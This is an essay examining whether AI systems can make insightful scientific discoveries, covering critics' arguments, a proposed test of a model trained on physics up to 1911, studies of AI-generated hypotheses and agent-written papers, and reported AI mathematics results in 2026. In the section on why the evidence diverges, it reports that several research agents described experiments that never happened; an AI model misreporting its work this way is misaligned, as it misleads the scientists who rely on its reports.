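The argument shows that a machine with more insight than any person is possible. It doesn't show that language models are such machines, that current training methods lead to them, or when anyone will build one. People knew from watching birds for thousands of years that heavy things can fly, but this didn't help them estimate when they would manage it themselves. Leslie, who writes the newsletter The Ruffian, complains that enthusiasts answer every gap in AI's abilities with "not yet", which no evidence could refute. That is a fair complaint about forecasts, but it doesn't apply to this argument, which is only about what is possible.

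### How Einstein found general relativity

MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute general relativity to Einstein's deep understanding of the relevant mathematics, his willingness to focus on one problem for many years, and creativity that drew on thought experiments as much as on physical ones, rather than just to accumulating data. Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, gives a fuller history of the discovery in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) and uses it to argue that current language models couldn't have made it.

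In 1907, while writing a review article, Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. Acceleration and gravity might therefore be the same thing, an idea now called the *equivalence principle*. By 1912 he had seen that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, which he didn't know, and he turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann for help. In 1913 they came very close to the right equations, but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about weak gravity. Einstein spent two years on a wrong theory before he went back. In November 1915 he presented four papers in four weeks, the last of which contained

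*R*ᵢₖ − ½*g*ᵢₖ*R* = −*κT*ᵢₖ.

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy that produce it.

AI systems look strong on much of this. Einstein needed a friend to supply the mathematics, whereas a language model has already been trained on it. A team of agents can work on one problem for the equivalent of many careers, though their memory is poor. Zahavy thinks current systems could in theory find an error like the one in 1913 by systematically dropping assumptions. He also accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915.

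Zahavy's doubt about the falling man rests on a distinction between three types of reasoning. *Deduction* works out what follows from a rule. If rain wets the street and it rained, then the street is wet. *Induction* finds a rule in many cases. *Abduction* proposes an explanation for something puzzling, for example that it may have rained because the street is wet. He argues that language models can do deduction and induction but are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that science requires.

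Zahavy says induction couldn't have produced the equivalence principle, because Newton's theory made almost no errors to learn from. Experiments had confirmed, to about one part in a billion, Newton's assumption that an object's resistance to being pushed matches the pull of gravity on it. Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and a system trained to fit data would probably have kept adding planets to explain it. Einstein got further by imagining what a person in an accelerating box would feel. Models trained on text have no physical experience of falling, so Zahavy proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act.

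Learning from data can go wrong even when there is plenty of it. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced different laws of gravity for different systems, all of them wrong, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper.

Einstein had little data, as Zahavy says, but he did have a contradiction to resolve. Newton's gravity acts instantly over any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy grants that an AI system could notice such contradictions, though he thinks choosing the right new axioms is a separate ability. A system could also have read that an object's resistance to being pushed and the pull of gravity on it agree to one part in a billion, for no known reason. A search for unexplained coincidences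 would rank this one near the top, and such a search wouldn't require a body. Einstein found the idea by imagining a fall, but that doesn't prove there was no other way to find it.

### "Only what we tell them to do"

The oldest objection to machine insight dates from 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

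Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him. He also asked how anyone could be sure that their own original work hadn't grown from a seed that a teacher planted. Soon afterwards Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that learned to play checkers better than he did, so he can't have told it which moves to make. Samuel still agreed with Lovelace, writing in 1960 that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in.

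In one sense that is true of any program, since its behaviour follows from its code, its data and some random numbers. But in that sense it is equally true of a brain, whose behaviour follows from genes and experience. In 2016 AlphaGo, the forerunner of AlphaGo Zero, played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that it estimated a human player would have a one in 10,000 chance of choosing. Move 37, as it is now known, helped AlphaGo win. AlphaGo's developers had told it the rules and what counted as winning.

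The objection still has some force about goals. People chose Go as the task and winning as the goal. Evolution, parents and funding agencies also shape scientists' goals, but a scientist can decide that the funded question is the wrong one.

### Sutton on imitation and discovery

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, makes a more exact objection in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded talk from June 2026. He starts from an old joke about a referee who calls a paper both novel and good, except that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. He thinks this describes generative AI. A model trained by *supervised learning*, meaning on examples of what to produce, gets its good output from the examples and its novel output from random choices, so its output can't be good and novel at once.

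He thinks such a model lacks part of Campbell's process for discovery, which requires variation, evaluation and selective retention. A model that picks its tokens partly at random has variation. But copying examples gives it no way to judge what it has just written, so a good new idea "flickers away and is lost".

Sutton finds a little variation in training itself, because developers set a network's numbers to small random values before it begins. They do this only once, and the network tends to lose its ability to learn as training continues. To counter this, his group periodically resets rarely used parts of the network to new random values.

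The objection applies to fewer systems than its headline suggests. Sutton exempts AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, and says some language models have been extended beyond supervised learning. Leading models now go through reinforcement learning with a checker, which supplies both the evaluation and the retention. Even a purely imitative model can be part of a larger process of discovery. Sutton's example is a person who asks for many pictures and keeps the best one. A program can do the person's job by checking 10,000 proofs from a model and keeping the valid ones.

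Sutton may also be too hard on supervised learning. His list of systems that have found things both novel and good includes AlphaFold, which learned mostly from known protein structures. When it correctly predicts a structure that nobody has measured, the result is both novel and good. He could answer that prediction isn't discovery, but then AlphaFold shouldn't be on his list.

Sutton argues that evaluation has to come from a person or a clear goal. Lean supplies a clear goal for proofs, but nobody has written a program that scores a new concept. On his account, systems trained by trial and error are therefore still weak at changing the space. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* also reports his separate complaint that most reinforcement learning methods can't yet learn continually.

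### Collins on inventing new language

Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the British laser builders, published his objection in September 2026, days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. He argues in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that human intelligence is located in groups. English, for example, belongs to all its speakers, and no individual controls how it changes. Scientists at a frontier likewise have to agree on what to look for and what counts as a result, inventing language for it as they go, and Collins argues that a system outside their community can't take part in this.

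One of his examples is BACON, a discovery program that Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, counts among the earliest attempts to automate science. People claimed in the 1980s that BACON had rediscovered Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion. For the law that relates a planet's distance from the sun (*D*) to the length of its year (*P*), its method was roughly this, with Earth's values set to 1:

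1. *D* and *P* rise together, so divide one by the other. *D*/*P* is 1 for Earth, 0.44 for Jupiter and 0.32 for Saturn.
2. That ratio falls as *D* rises, so multiply the two. *D*²/*P* is 1, 2.28 and 3.09.
3. This new quantity rises as the ratio falls, so multiply those. *D*³/*P*² is 1.00 for all three planets, which is Kepler's law.

Collins points out that someone had already given BACON clean data that fitted the law, whereas Kepler first had to work out the distances from raw observations and separate the pattern from the noise. He allows that computers can make real discoveries in closed domains such as chess, much of mathematics and protein folding, where everyone agrees on the objects and rules. This concession covers most of what AI has achieved in research so far.

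Some of the best evidence against Collins's view of open domains comes from his own career. He spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics. In a 2006 test, physicists who read written answers from him and from a specialist couldn't reliably tell them apart. Talking with the physicists had been enough for him to learn to speak like one. A language model has been trained on far more of what physicists write than Collins has read, and many physicists now have conversations with it every day.

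Collins could reply that he was present while the language changed, whereas a model learns from the written record afterwards. Scientists try out new terms in corridors and at conferences long before they publish them, which is a real handicap for a model with a knowledge cutoff. Researchers could reduce this handicap by including the model in their daily discussions. AI agents can also develop a language among themselves. Shalyt and colleagues cite experiments in which cooperating agents drifted from ordinary language towards codes suited to their task. People might not understand these codes, but Collins's argument requires a community that invents language, and it isn't obvious that its members have to be human.

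### Wolf on good students

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, was an excellent student but, by his own account, a mediocre researcher. He could predict exam questions in school, but during his doctorate he found it hard to question anything he had learned. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), he argues that developers are building the same kind of student because they train and test models on questions with known answers, and that they will end up with "a country of yes-men on servers". A breakthrough, he says, requires someone to ask whether everybody is wrong, as Copernicus did when he went against everything he had been taught.

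Shalyt and colleagues describe how training might cause this, since next-token prediction and rewards based on human preferences both favour conventional answers. When a model's answer conflicts with the majority view in a field, the model moves towards the majority. The physicists Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller went against expectations for years before they discovered a new class of superconductors in 1986, whereas a model that updated towards the consensus would have stopped early.

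Developers can partly get round this by telling models to doubt an answer, as OpenAI did when it had groups of agents try to prove opposite answers to the Navier–Stokes problem. The model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture went against what Erdős himself believed. When a checker determines the reward, a model gets no reward for agreeing with the majority if the majority is wrong. Wolf's remark that language models had not produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts was reasonable in early 2025 but is now out of date.

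Wolf also overstates the value of doubt. His example of Einstein failing a university entrance exam is weak, since Einstein was 16, about two years younger than most candidates, and did very well in mathematics and physics. Copernicus is remembered for rejecting accepted ideas, but thousands of others who did so were wrong and have been forgotten. If one in a thousand challenges to the textbooks is right, a model that challenges everything will produce 999 false alarms for each discovery. Shalyt and colleagues similarly argue that new ideas are easy to produce and that the hard part is estimating which will be worth the effort.

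Wolf anticipated that people would cite AI's impressive results against him. He calls move 37 a good student's answer to a question already set by the rules of Go, and says that the equivalent of Einstein's work would be to invent Go. He expected AI to find unusually elegant proofs soon and didn't think they would count. New theorems therefore can't refute his position, but this makes it a claim about very rare events, since he estimates that discoveries that change a field happen once or twice a year. He thinks these discoveries account for most scientific progress. If other research matters more than he thinks, AI systems that are only good students could still speed up research a great deal.

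### A model that knows only the physics of 1911

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it finds general relativity. Wolf had proposed a similar test, using a discovery not yet available to the model.

A model trained on everything up to 1911 could read about the equivalence principle, the idea that Zahavy thinks machines can't come up with. Einstein had it in 1907, and in 1911 he published a paper that used it to predict that the sun bends starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc. The model would still have to work out that gravity is curvature, as Einstein did in 1912. The geometry was decades old, so in Boden's terms that step combined two known ideas and changed the conceptual space as a result. The full theory predicts about twice as much bending, 1.7 seconds of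 arc, and examiners could check whether the model reaches that figure. To test whether a model could come up with the equivalence principle itself, they would need a cutoff of 1906.

None of the critics has made a prediction for every version of the test, but their arguments have fairly clear implications:

| Position | What it implies for a large model trained on old physics |
|---|---|
| Zahavy | It fails with a 1906 cutoff, and does better the more of Einstein's assumptions it has |
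| Sutton | It fails if it only imitates text, but could succeed if it has a way to score its own theories |
| Collins | It can't settle what counts as evidence, but could succeed if people have already done so |
| Wolf | It fails unless someone else asks the right question |
| The possibility argument | Nothing, since it makes no claim about any particular model |

Researchers have already made small attempts. Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and described the accelerating-box thought experiment to it, hoping it would arrive at relativity and quantum mechanics. 张 reports that the model once suggested light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but that it mostly produced text that sounded like old physics. Nick Levine and colleagues built a larger model with a training cutoff at the end of 1930. It sometimes answered questions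 about the 1950s correctly, because documents can be misdated and digital copies of old texts can contain later material.

These failures are almost no evidence about machine insight, because models of this size couldn't do original physics even if they were trained on modern text. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, which describes one version of Hla's model, gives 3.29 billion parameters and 22 billion tokens of old text. Training it therefore took about 6 × 3.29 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one fifty-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Its context holds 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, which is too little for eight years of thought. *Introducing talkie* gives 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens for Levine's model, which works out to about a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute.

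A much larger model would be a better test, but there may not be enough text from 1911 or earlier to train one. Nesov's 2026 frontier model trained on about 600 times as many tokens as Levine's. If a large model with a 1911 cutoff failed, examiners would have to work out whether it lacked insight or had trained on too little text. They could give it increasingly hard problems from the same period that require only deduction. If it solved those as well as a leading physicist of 1911 but still never thought of curvature, Zahavy's case would be much stronger. A single failure would prove little, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

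Success would refute the claim that language models can't change a space of ideas, provided that nothing had leaked and the examiners hadn't given the answer away. The second condition is hard to meet. Asking for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity already supplies the question, which Wolf considers the main part of the work. That question also has more than one answer. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published such a theory in 1912 and 1913, and it was a respectable rival to Einstein's, but it gave the wrong motion for Mercury and no bending of light.

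Suppose a thousand copies of the model each proposed a theory, and one of the theories was general relativity. Examiners in 2026 would recognise it immediately, but a physicist in 1911 would have had to choose it from the thousand without knowing the answer, as in any real discovery. A fair test would therefore require the model to submit one theory, with reasons for preferring it to Nordström's and an observation that could decide between the two.

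Success wouldn't show that the model could find the next great theory of physics, because general relativity could be worked out by reasoning in 1911 and the next theory may not be. Shalyt and colleagues suggest also testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws, which would avoid leaks from later documents. If systems could find simple laws in those worlds and rediscover the old theories in ours, but still found nothing comparable in present-day physics, the obstacle might be in physics itself. The remaining laws might be too complicated, or too expensive to test.

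## Have AI systems shown insight? The evidence

The evidence on whether existing AI systems have insight seems to conflict. Researchers who study the ideas AI models propose mostly find shortcomings in those ideas. Yet in 2026 AI models solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, including one that was 167 years old.

### Hypotheses judged by the scientists who knew the question

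*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI-generated ideas. The researchers took 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and invited their authors to judge AI hypotheses based on their own papers. A language model extracted each paper's central puzzle, background and hypotheses. Then 26 models were given only the puzzle and background, and proposed their own hypotheses. Each author rated five of these for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. In all, 6,749 scientists took part, and after removing careless answers the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of them.

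Chat models that answer straight away tended to converge on similar hypotheses, but reasoning models, which work through a question before answering, produced hypotheses as varied as the human authors' own. Other studies are less favourable. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) tested ideas for student products and found that newer models gave more varied ideas than older ones but still fell short of people. It also found that asking a model for many more ideas, which costs almost nothing, brought its coverage close to the human level.

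The models' clearest weakness was in proposing *null hypotheses*, which predict that an expected effect is absent (for example, that a blood pressure drug has no effect on sleep). Only 0.8% of the human papers contained one, and every model proposed them far less often than that. In 90.6% of the cases where the human paper contained a null hypothesis, none of the models proposed one. Bao and colleagues suspect that models learn this from the scientific literature, because scientists seldom publish negative findings. It could be a handicap, since some important ideas are claims of absence, such as Einstein's claim that physics did not need the ether.

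But the study measured what models do without being asked, which isn't the same as what they can do. Much of AI's best-known mathematics in 2026 consists of disproofs, including the unit distance result, so models can evidently show that a conjecture is false when asked to.

AI models judged the hypotheses poorly. Bao and colleagues tested three models, and none of their ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, so each model accounted for at most about 12% of the variation. Scientists gave weak ideas low ratings, while the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. The models also favoured AI-generated hypotheses. On a scale from 1 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave these an average of 6.67 for novelty, compared with 4.36 for the authors' own hypotheses.

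Bao and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings. It learned to score each hypothesis. If two hypotheses have scores *a* and *b*, the method assumes that a scientist prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means 73%. In 69% of cases, the biology version picked the hypothesis a scientist had found more novel, while the best existing reward models did little better than chance. Independent reviewers at 46 conferences agreed with each other about 61% of the time. The comparison is loose because the reviewers were judging whole papers, but like Tong and colleagues' work on citations, it suggests that some scientific taste can be learned from examples.

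These results are somewhat old. The three judges date from the first half of 2025, and 19 of the 26 models that wrote hypotheses were chat models without reasoning. Each model had only one round to answer. The scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue them, regardless of how highly they rated them. When deciding whether they would pursue a hypothesis, respondents gave its probability of being true more than twice the weight of its novelty. Bednorz and Müller's idea of looking for superconductors among ceramics might not have done well in such a survey.

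A good rating for an idea doesn't guarantee good research, either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews earlier work in which judges rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas, but less feasible. When experts carried out the ideas, the AI's advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the projects based on human ideas.

### A society of 936 agents

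A study published in November 2026 looked at completed research instead of proposals. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues had 936 AI agents write 936 studies over twelve weeks. People in 35 laboratories supplied the computers, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the agents' experiments were on small language models, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

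The researchers compared 202 of the agents' papers with matched human preprints. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored about two points higher for rigour and for keeping claims in line with the evidence. They scored 0.39 lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. But the judges were two Gemini models, and Bao and colleagues' results give little reason to trust AI judges on novelty. If these judges also favoured AI's work, the true gap in novelty is larger. The agents' lead in overall quality came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results.

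A second comparison doesn't depend on such ratings. The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, which means getting a model to learn new things without forgetting old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies on it with 166 papers that leading conferences had accepted. Ninety percent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, a phenomenon or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agent studies. Seventy-six percent of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agent studies. Most agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves.

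This comparison disadvantages the agents more than it appears to, because the human papers had already been accepted by conferences that reject most submissions and favour new methods. Even so, Maier reports that where agents and people had asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into something others could use, which makes the agents close to what Wolf meant by a good student.

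The agents reported negative results much more readily than Bao and colleagues' models did. Only 22.6% of their studies supported the main hypothesis, in a community where negative results came to earn as much credit as positive ones. But in 68% of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, the agents wrongly treated this as proof that no effect existed.

### The Riemann hypothesis in August

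The mathematics of 2026 gives a very different impression. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number *k* had a 1/ln *k* chance of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498, or 129 fewer. The hypothesis implies that as the upper limit rises, this error never grows much faster than the limit's square root, which for a million is 1,000.

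Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

The input *s* can be a complex number, and mathematicians extend the function to inputs where the sum doesn't settle on a value. A zero is an input at which the extended function equals zero, and the zeros that matter all have a real part between 0 and 1. Riemann thought it very likely that their real part is always exactly 1/2, which would put them on a single line.

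In August 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Claude soon gave up on the hypothesis and turned to the question of what proportion of the zeros can be proved to lie on the critical line. Norman Levinson had shown in 1974 that more than a third do. Brian Conrey raised this to two-fifths in 1989, and by 2020 the figure was about 41.6%. Claude raised it to 67.2%, after trying 650 ideas that didn't work and giving the checking to 60 other copies of itself.

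The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. He also said there was no route from such methods to the Riemann hypothesis. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line wouldn't be enough, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros would make up 0% of the total.

People seem to have contributed little to the argument. Scientific American reports that they mostly offered encouragement, such as telling Claude to "believe in itself". The paper, which lists Claude as its author, gives them slightly more credit. It says that Jarred Sumner of Anthropic posed the problem and guided the investigation. Two of the company's mathematicians then studied the result and related it to earlier work. Anthropic describes the result fairly modestly, as an example of AI extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

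### The proof in November

AI's next result came much closer, showing that no zero lies more than 3/8 from the line (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Before that, mathematicians could not rule out zeros at distances arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1/2. Then on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, made with Claude, of the full hypothesis and a more general version.

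Alpöge, a number theorist, gave Claude expert guidance through months of repeated work, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). But he also said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026). It is hard to tell from these accounts which of them had the decisive insight, if there was one.

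It is also hard to tell what the insight was. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. By the next day, members of the Lean community had confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code proved it, and that the proof didn't exploit a bug in Lean. They could check all this without understanding the argument. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had set out in advance what such a check should cover.

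Early opinions of the ideas are mixed. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Dehaye, in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (2026), was shocked to find many of the same ideas in it as in his own earlier research on the zeta function, but doesn't find it elegant. The mathematician Kit Yates, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), thinks it may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37.

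On 25 November, Anthropic released a more readable version of the proof, 478,000 lines long and again made with Claude. Dehaye reports that more than 2,000 further changes hardly shortened it. That might mean the proof has no simple idea behind it, but the changes covered only two days. *Society of AI Scientists, GRH Polymath, literature tools benchmarked* (Torres, 2026) describes a public project to extract a human-readable proof and study any new mathematics in it. Aaronson expects the work to take years.

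### Hundreds of manuscripts and one algorithm

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing 377 results by Quanta Magazine's count. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. On these figures, it made publishable progress on roughly one in eleven problems, with almost no help from experts.

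OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics. Aaronson noted in November that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. The count of 377 may therefore fall a little, but probably not enough to change the overall conclusion.

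A single result from late November is more informative about insight, because experts have worked through it. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for *minimum spanning trees*. The task is to connect a set of towns as cheaply as possible, given the cost of each possible cable between them. The ideal method takes a number of steps proportional to the number of possible cables. Researchers achieved this in 1995 with an algorithm that makes random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle came extremely close without randomness, but no one had closed the small remaining gap since.

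The new algorithm closes it, though the improvement over Chazelle's algorithm is too small to matter in practice. Aaronson quotes the three experts as writing that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra produced the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas. The experts had a strong incentive to claim the ideas as their own if they could, so their statement is good evidence that the ideas came from the model.

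### New, surprising and natural

In August 2026 Timothy Gowers proposed a test for whether AI had reached human level across a much wider range of mathematics. AI would have to prove theorems by methods that are new, surprising and hard to find by accident, yet seem beautiful and natural in hindsight. He admitted that it is difficult to say exactly what would count.

The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in July meets some of these conditions. The conjecture, then 87 years old, was that if a polynomial formula for moving points around stretches volumes by the same factor everywhere, another polynomial formula can undo it. Any formula of this type that sends two different points to the same place is a counterexample, which anyone can check with algebra. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that Claude Fable found one working alone, and that Terence Tao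 thought it "highly unlikely" to have come from brute force. The counterexample was certainly surprising and apparently hard to stumble on, but Gowers also asked for a method, and a counterexample can be a lucky find with no method behind it.

The unit distance construction does better on this point, since Tao could explain in three steps why it works and other mathematicians soon used the idea elsewhere. The spanning tree algorithm may too, now that people have simplified it. Nobody understands the Riemann proof yet, so it is too early to judge whether its method seems natural in hindsight. If the eventual explanation is long and ugly, the proof will have shown that AI can solve the hardest problems without meeting Gowers's standard.

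When OpenAI announced its ten August results, the company's Noam Brown said that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay from the same month, likewise found no case of AI developing a substantial new conceptual framework. It sorted AI's results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. In Boden's terms, AI was combining ideas and exploring a conceptual space but not changing it.

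Brown also said that Astra had failed to solve other major problems, but an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem about five weeks later. The Riemann proof and the spanning tree algorithm are not counterexamples, so it is no longer reasonable to suspect that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

Brown's remark about new branches still holds, but the evidence for it has weakened. Nuccio's description of the Riemann proof suggests that it combines an enormous amount of existing theory. The proof may also have required something new, which the public project may uncover. The nearest thing to progress on conjectures is Claude's switch to a different question in August. Andrew Sutherland of MIT took this as further evidence that AI can do more than solve the problems people give it. But Claude chose an existing question, which mathematicians had been working on for decades.

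### An enzyme and a theory of gravity

On 23 September, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes, but in early October nobody yet knew what it does. A search like this looks among known kinds of things, and so far there is no sign that it required a new way of looking at the problem.

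The origin of the finding is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his colleagues there had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had done more to guide the search than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them. If Mestre is right about the guidance, people chose where to look, which was probably the most creative part of the work.

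Some observers think it is a mistake to ask whether AI made the discovery. *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports the view that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools, so calling one system the discoverer misrepresents science. That is sensible advice about credit, but it matters less for research speed, which depends on how much of the work still needs people.

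In theoretical physics, the Stanford researcher Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a proposal on 25 November for combining gravity with quantum theory. According to Torres, Chandrasekaran developed several of the calculations and proofs in long exchanges with GPT-6 Astra. Torres didn't say whether the central idea also came from those exchanges. If the proposal is correct, it would be closer to a new framework than anything AI has helped produce in biology, but no specialist had commented publicly by the end of November.

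### Why the two kinds of evidence diverge

The simplest explanation, which must be at least partly right, is that the mathematics came from newer and stronger models. Bao and colleagues tested systems about a year older than the models that produced the summer's results. But recent models have also done badly at open-ended research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 that spent six days on two open problems, with a computing budget and no scientific help. It did a lot of engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers for lack of substantive progress.

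The Into the Unknown test gave nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra, open research questions from American national laboratories. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), an automated French summary of a report in The Decoder, states that none of the 135 papers met all the experts' requirements, although Astra's were the best. A few weeks later, another 2026 model in the same family supplied the main ideas for the spanning tree algorithm, so the age of the models can't explain the whole difference between the two results.

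The tasks also differ, because a proposal has to contain a good question, while a proof answers a question that somebody else has already chosen. Riemann had picked out the important statement in 1859, and generations of mathematicians had confirmed that it was worth proving. The two bodies of evidence also hardly overlap in subject. Bao and colleagues left out the main preprint server for mathematics and computer science, partly because models might have memorised its papers and partly because mathematicians seldom frame their work as testing hypotheses.

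Checking probably makes the biggest difference. Into the Unknown reports that 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, and that several agents had described experiments that never happened. Lean would reject an invented step in a proof, so a model's bad attempts never reach the public. Claude tried 650 unsuccessful ideas on the zeta function. Mathematicians surveyed on a random selection of those would have judged the ideas poor, even though they came from the same model that impressed Maynard.

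Surveys therefore measure an AI system's typical idea, while announcements of theorems show its best one. Bao and colleagues note that their averages don't rule out an occasional exceptional proposal. In mathematics the best idea matters most, because rejecting the other 650 takes little effort. The typical idea matters much more in medicine, where every idea needs an expensive test.

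## From more research effort to faster progress

A world with ten times as many researchers would probably not make discoveries ten times as fast. To estimate how much faster it would go, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses an *idea production function*, a standard formula in the economics of growth:

growth of technology = *α* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

- *A* is the level of technology. Economists usually measure it by *total factor productivity*, meaning how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. The left side is the percentage by which *A* grows in a year.
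- *S* is research effort, expressed as a number of researchers working at the same time.
- *α* (alpha) is a constant that makes the formula match observed growth.
- *λ* (lambda) sets how much extra researchers add. If it is 1, doubling their number doubles the rate of progress. If it is lower, doubling them achieves less.
- *β* (beta) sets how quickly research gets harder as technology advances.

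### Two kinds of diminishing returns

Economists call the effect behind *β* "fishing out", because people find the easy ideas first. The best-known evidence comes from Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In a 2017 version of the paper, they estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate.

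The 2017 version also gives a *β* of 3.4 for the whole economy, between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields, and only 0.2 for chips. Chips have a low *β* even though output per chip researcher fell faster than in the economy as a whole, because *β* measures how much harder research gets for each unit of progress. Chips improved by 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7% a year, which gives a *β* of 7/35, or 0.2. The same growth in research effort would therefore produce far more progress in a field like chips than in one like corn.

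*λ* accounts for the "stepping on toes" effect, in which more people working at once means more of them unknowingly duplicate each other's work. It is hard to measure because the number of researchers and the level of technology have risen together, so it is unclear which made each researcher less productive. MacAskill and Moorhouse follow Bloom and colleagues in setting *λ* to 0.75, and mention other evidence that it is above 0.5. With this value, *β* is 2.4 rather than the 3.1 it would be if extra researchers never duplicated each other's work (*λ* = 1), because duplication explains part of the fall in productivity.

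Technology grows at a constant rate when that rate equals *λ* times the growth rate of research effort, divided by *β*. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so with these values technology should grow by 0.75 × 4%/2.4 = 1.25% a year, which is roughly what has happened.

### A century in a decade

A hundredfold rise in parallel effort gives an immediate speed-up of 100^0.75, or about 32. The speed-up then shrinks, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. If effort went back to growing at 4% a year, research speed would fall from 32 times normal to about 17 times after one year and 3.5 times after ten. Those ten years would still produce about 83 years of ordinary progress.

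To get a full century of progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate what would keep research at ten times its normal speed for ten years:

1. *S*^0.75 has to rise tenfold at the start, so *S* has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
2. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast as usual. To compensate, effort has to grow ten times as fast as usual, or 40% a year. Over ten years that is a factor of 1.4¹⁰, or about 29.
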